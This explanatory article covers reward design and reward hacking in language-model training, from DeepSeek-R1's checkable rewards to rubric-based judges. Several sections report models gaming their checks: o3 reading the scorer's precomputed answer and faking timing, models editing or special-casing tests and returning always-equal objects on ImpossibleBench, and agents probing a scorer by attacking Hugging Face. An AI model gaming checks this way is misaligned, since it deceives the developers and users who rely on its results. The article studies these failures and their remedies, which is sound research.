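The errors can be oddly specific. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, several of which also mentioned creatures excessively. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to reward these mentions, so this is an example of the accidental high scores that Karpathy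 warned about.

### DeepSeek-R1 and answers a computer can check

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a set of tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a language model could learn from such rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning.

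R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight. For math problems, the accuracy part was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming contests, it came from running the model's code on test cases. The format part rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but neither part rewarded the reasoning itself.

The training compared the model's attempts with one another:

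1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

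Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward cancels out because every answer gets it. The correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about -0.6. If all 16 were correct or all 16 were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Self-play automatically gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength, but DeepSeek had to find problems that its model could solve only some of the time.

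DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit them. Retraining them to fix each flaw would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

AlphaZero's approach of rewarding the result and leaving the method to the program also worked well on problems written in ordinary language. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The score reached 86.7 percent when the model gave its most common answer from several attempts.

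The reward was easy to write partly because DeepSeek chose tasks with answers that were easy to check. The training data included 26,000 math questions but no proofs, because proofs in ordinary language are hard to check, and proof checkers need them in a formal language. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, so a model that guessed among four options would earn the full reward a quarter of the time. For some contest problems the original tests weren't public, so the team had a language model write programs to generate new ones. They used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests, and known wrong solutions to select tests that caught mistakes.

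R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its reward did nothing to discourage this. For the full version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. DeepSeek had to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability, much as KataGo's designers had to decide how many points a win was worth.

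DeepSeek trained two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, with another language model, rather than people, judging which answer was better. The judge compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to score long answers higher.

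DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), preference rewards were feasible only after earlier training had made the model's reasoning more robust.

The final stage still improved R1's general answers considerably. Its score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. But DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging instructions to create the comparisons for its reward model, so some of the gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

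*DeepSeek-R1* is optimistic about any task that an automatic check can evaluate, however hard people find it. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable reward, it calls scaling up reinforcement learning "an open challenge".

### Models that game the checks

An automatic check can be exact and still reward the wrong thing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gives examples from OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that the routine seemed to finish almost instantly.

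On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR detected such behavior in 0.7 percent of o3's runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. o3 did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

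The true rates may be higher. METR looked for cheating in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model review the transcripts. When it tried both methods on an older Claude model, the first found three real cases and the second found four, but only two cases were in both sets.

o3 wasn't learning from METR's scores, so they weren't rewards. METR takes o3's cheating as evidence of what the model had learned from similar tasks in training. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how often cheating earned a reward during training.

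Modern language models have much more information about what people want than the boat in CoastRunners, which had no way to detect that its designers wanted it to finish the race. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-processor task fit the user's intentions, o3 answered no all 10 times. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions and, MIRI reports, in 95 percent when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. METR had also paid people to get high scores on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

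It can be hard to tell cheating from a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by giving models programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by breaking their instructions. The models were told to follow the written description, not to edit the tests, and to stop if a test was wrong. In one task, the model had to write a function that counted certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer was 2, but the researchers had changed the test to expect 3.

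OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks that involved repairing real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of those based on short contest problems. In another version of the repair tasks, the researchers kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. No ordinary program can pass both, but GPT-5 passed 54 percent of these tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the values needed to pass, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

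Two fairly cheap changes reduced the cheating. Both rows for each change in the table use tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, on contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, on contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, on repair tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
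| Option to stop and ask for human help, on repair tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero in the models Zhong and colleagues tried, but the models then solved fewer of the solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and prevented them from editing the tests, but it did not prevent other kinds of cheating.

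These figures don't measure how often models cheat at ordinary work, where an honest solution usually passes, but they do show a risk in training. If a training problem accidentally included a faulty test, a model could earn the reward only by cheating, and training would reinforce the cheating.

### Does learning to cheat affect other behavior?

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during the company's own training. Under some conditions, the models also behaved worse elsewhere, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging work. A badly specified reward for a language model could therefore do more damage than the faulty code it rewards. This risk doesn't arise when a Go program learns to exploit its scoring rule, because the program does nothing but play Go.

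In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside a company's training system. A commenter on their post pointed out that bad behavior was rare in every evaluation except Frame Colleague. The commenter also noticed that models had behaved worst, on average, after training with a prompt that asked them to cheat, which seemed to conflict with Anthropic's results. The error bars were fairly wide, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this. The effect seems to be real in at least some settings, but how large it is and what prevents it are still open questions.

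### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

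| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first estimate is close to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the last is nearly seven working weeks. The interval in the middle row is very wide because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

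Sol did the same things in all three rows, and only METR's decision about what to count as success changed. The passing attack on KataGo raised a similar question about what counts as a win, but there the researchers could at least cite a published scoring rule.

The following month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of those that tried to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so they were in the same situation as models tested on ImpossibleBench, but outside a controlled experiment. The investigators inferred the agents' aims from their messages and written reasoning, and used sometimes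 unreliable AI tools to read the huge amount of text. If they are right, the agents targeted the scorer itself, which AlphaZero could never have done.

### Capability rose anyway

Models have kept improving despite imperfect rewards. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, about four times as long, even when every detected cheating attempt counts as a failure. The comparison is rough because the confidence intervals overlap and METR revised its tasks between the two estimates. Better rewards may also explain only part of the gain, since developers change many things from one model to the next. R1-Zero gives clearer evidence because its math score rose fivefold from reinforcement learning alone.

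It is less clear whether models are cheating less. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, so a developer can apparently reduce cheating. The improvement was smaller among OpenAI's models, and in general the more capable models cheated more. Sol's record eight months later makes it hard to argue that cheating is declining across the industry.

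Developers have a commercial reason to stop models from cheating, because customers don't want programs that only appear to work. But penalizing every cheat a monitor catches may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then repair them. A low cheating rate in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, could mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR found Sol's fairly open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior.

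### Written criteria for open-ended answers

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should do, like the marking scheme for an exam essay. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and another language model judged the answers. In one version of the method, the reward is:

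reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether it is safe to add ibuprofen. An invented rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
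| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the drugs interact | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't tell the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the long answer also includes a false claim about vitamins, it still gets the full reward, because no criterion covers vitamins.

A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as matching the known answer, so R1-Zero's accuracy reward and this table belong on the same scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which training with verifiable rewards for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than training with either alone.

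Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with their best method scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. Training on a fixed list of general criteria worked less well than training on rubrics written for each question. AlphaZero used the same reward in every game of chess, but this method needed a new rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions. The researchers had a language model write the rubrics.

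Much of the benefit came from expert knowledge rather than from the checklist. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on overall ratings scored 23.9 percent on HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7 percent, and using a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9 percent. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8 percent.

In the main comparison, Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both training and evaluation. Some of the gain could therefore have come from the model learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The improvement of up to 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test is harder to explain this way.

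Three of the same researchers, all at Scale AI, later studied this problem directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. At intervals they identified criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked a panel of three leading models whether the answers really met them:

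exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

The exploitation rate on medical questions rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weaker judge, so by the end most of the newly earned credit was undeserved. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until training ended.

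The weaker judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, did not state the required point, or only mentioned the right topic.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple way to think about such errors:

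judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Random noise in a judge's ratings tends to average out over many answers, as AlphaZero's misleading labels did over many games. But if the judge has a consistent bias, such as favoring long or flattering answers, training will produce more of those answers.

One remedy, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step of training, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same list every time. According to a stronger judge, this improved results by up to 3 percent on a difficult part of HealthBench and up to 7 percent on a set of research questions. However, it can't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

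### Would more checking be enough?

Checking a model's answers during training can be expensive. R1-Zero trained on 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. If a person spent five minutes on each (an invented figure), marking them would take about 220 working years. A program can compare 5.3 million numbers with an answer key for almost nothing. Judging the answers against rubrics would require tens of millions of decisions by another language model, and Mahmoud and colleagues say that weak judges remain common partly because strong ones cost much more.

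For math problems with known answers, rewards are harder to specify than in board games mainly because someone has to collect the problems and verify the answers. After that, the reward is nearly as exact as the result of a Go game. Rewards for programming are less exact, since tests never cover everything a user might want. Developers can improve them by adding tests, repairing faulty ones and preventing the model from accessing the scoring program.

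For medical advice, a better judge would not have solved the problem, because it would still have been applying an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong judges to compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things.

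A developer could add criteria for accuracy and length, and the next model might do better. But somebody has to notice which criteria are missing, and people don't always agree on what a good answer is. The panel's models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Hiring more graders would make the average of their opinions more reliable, but there is no rule for deciding who is right when they disagree about what a patient most needs to hear.
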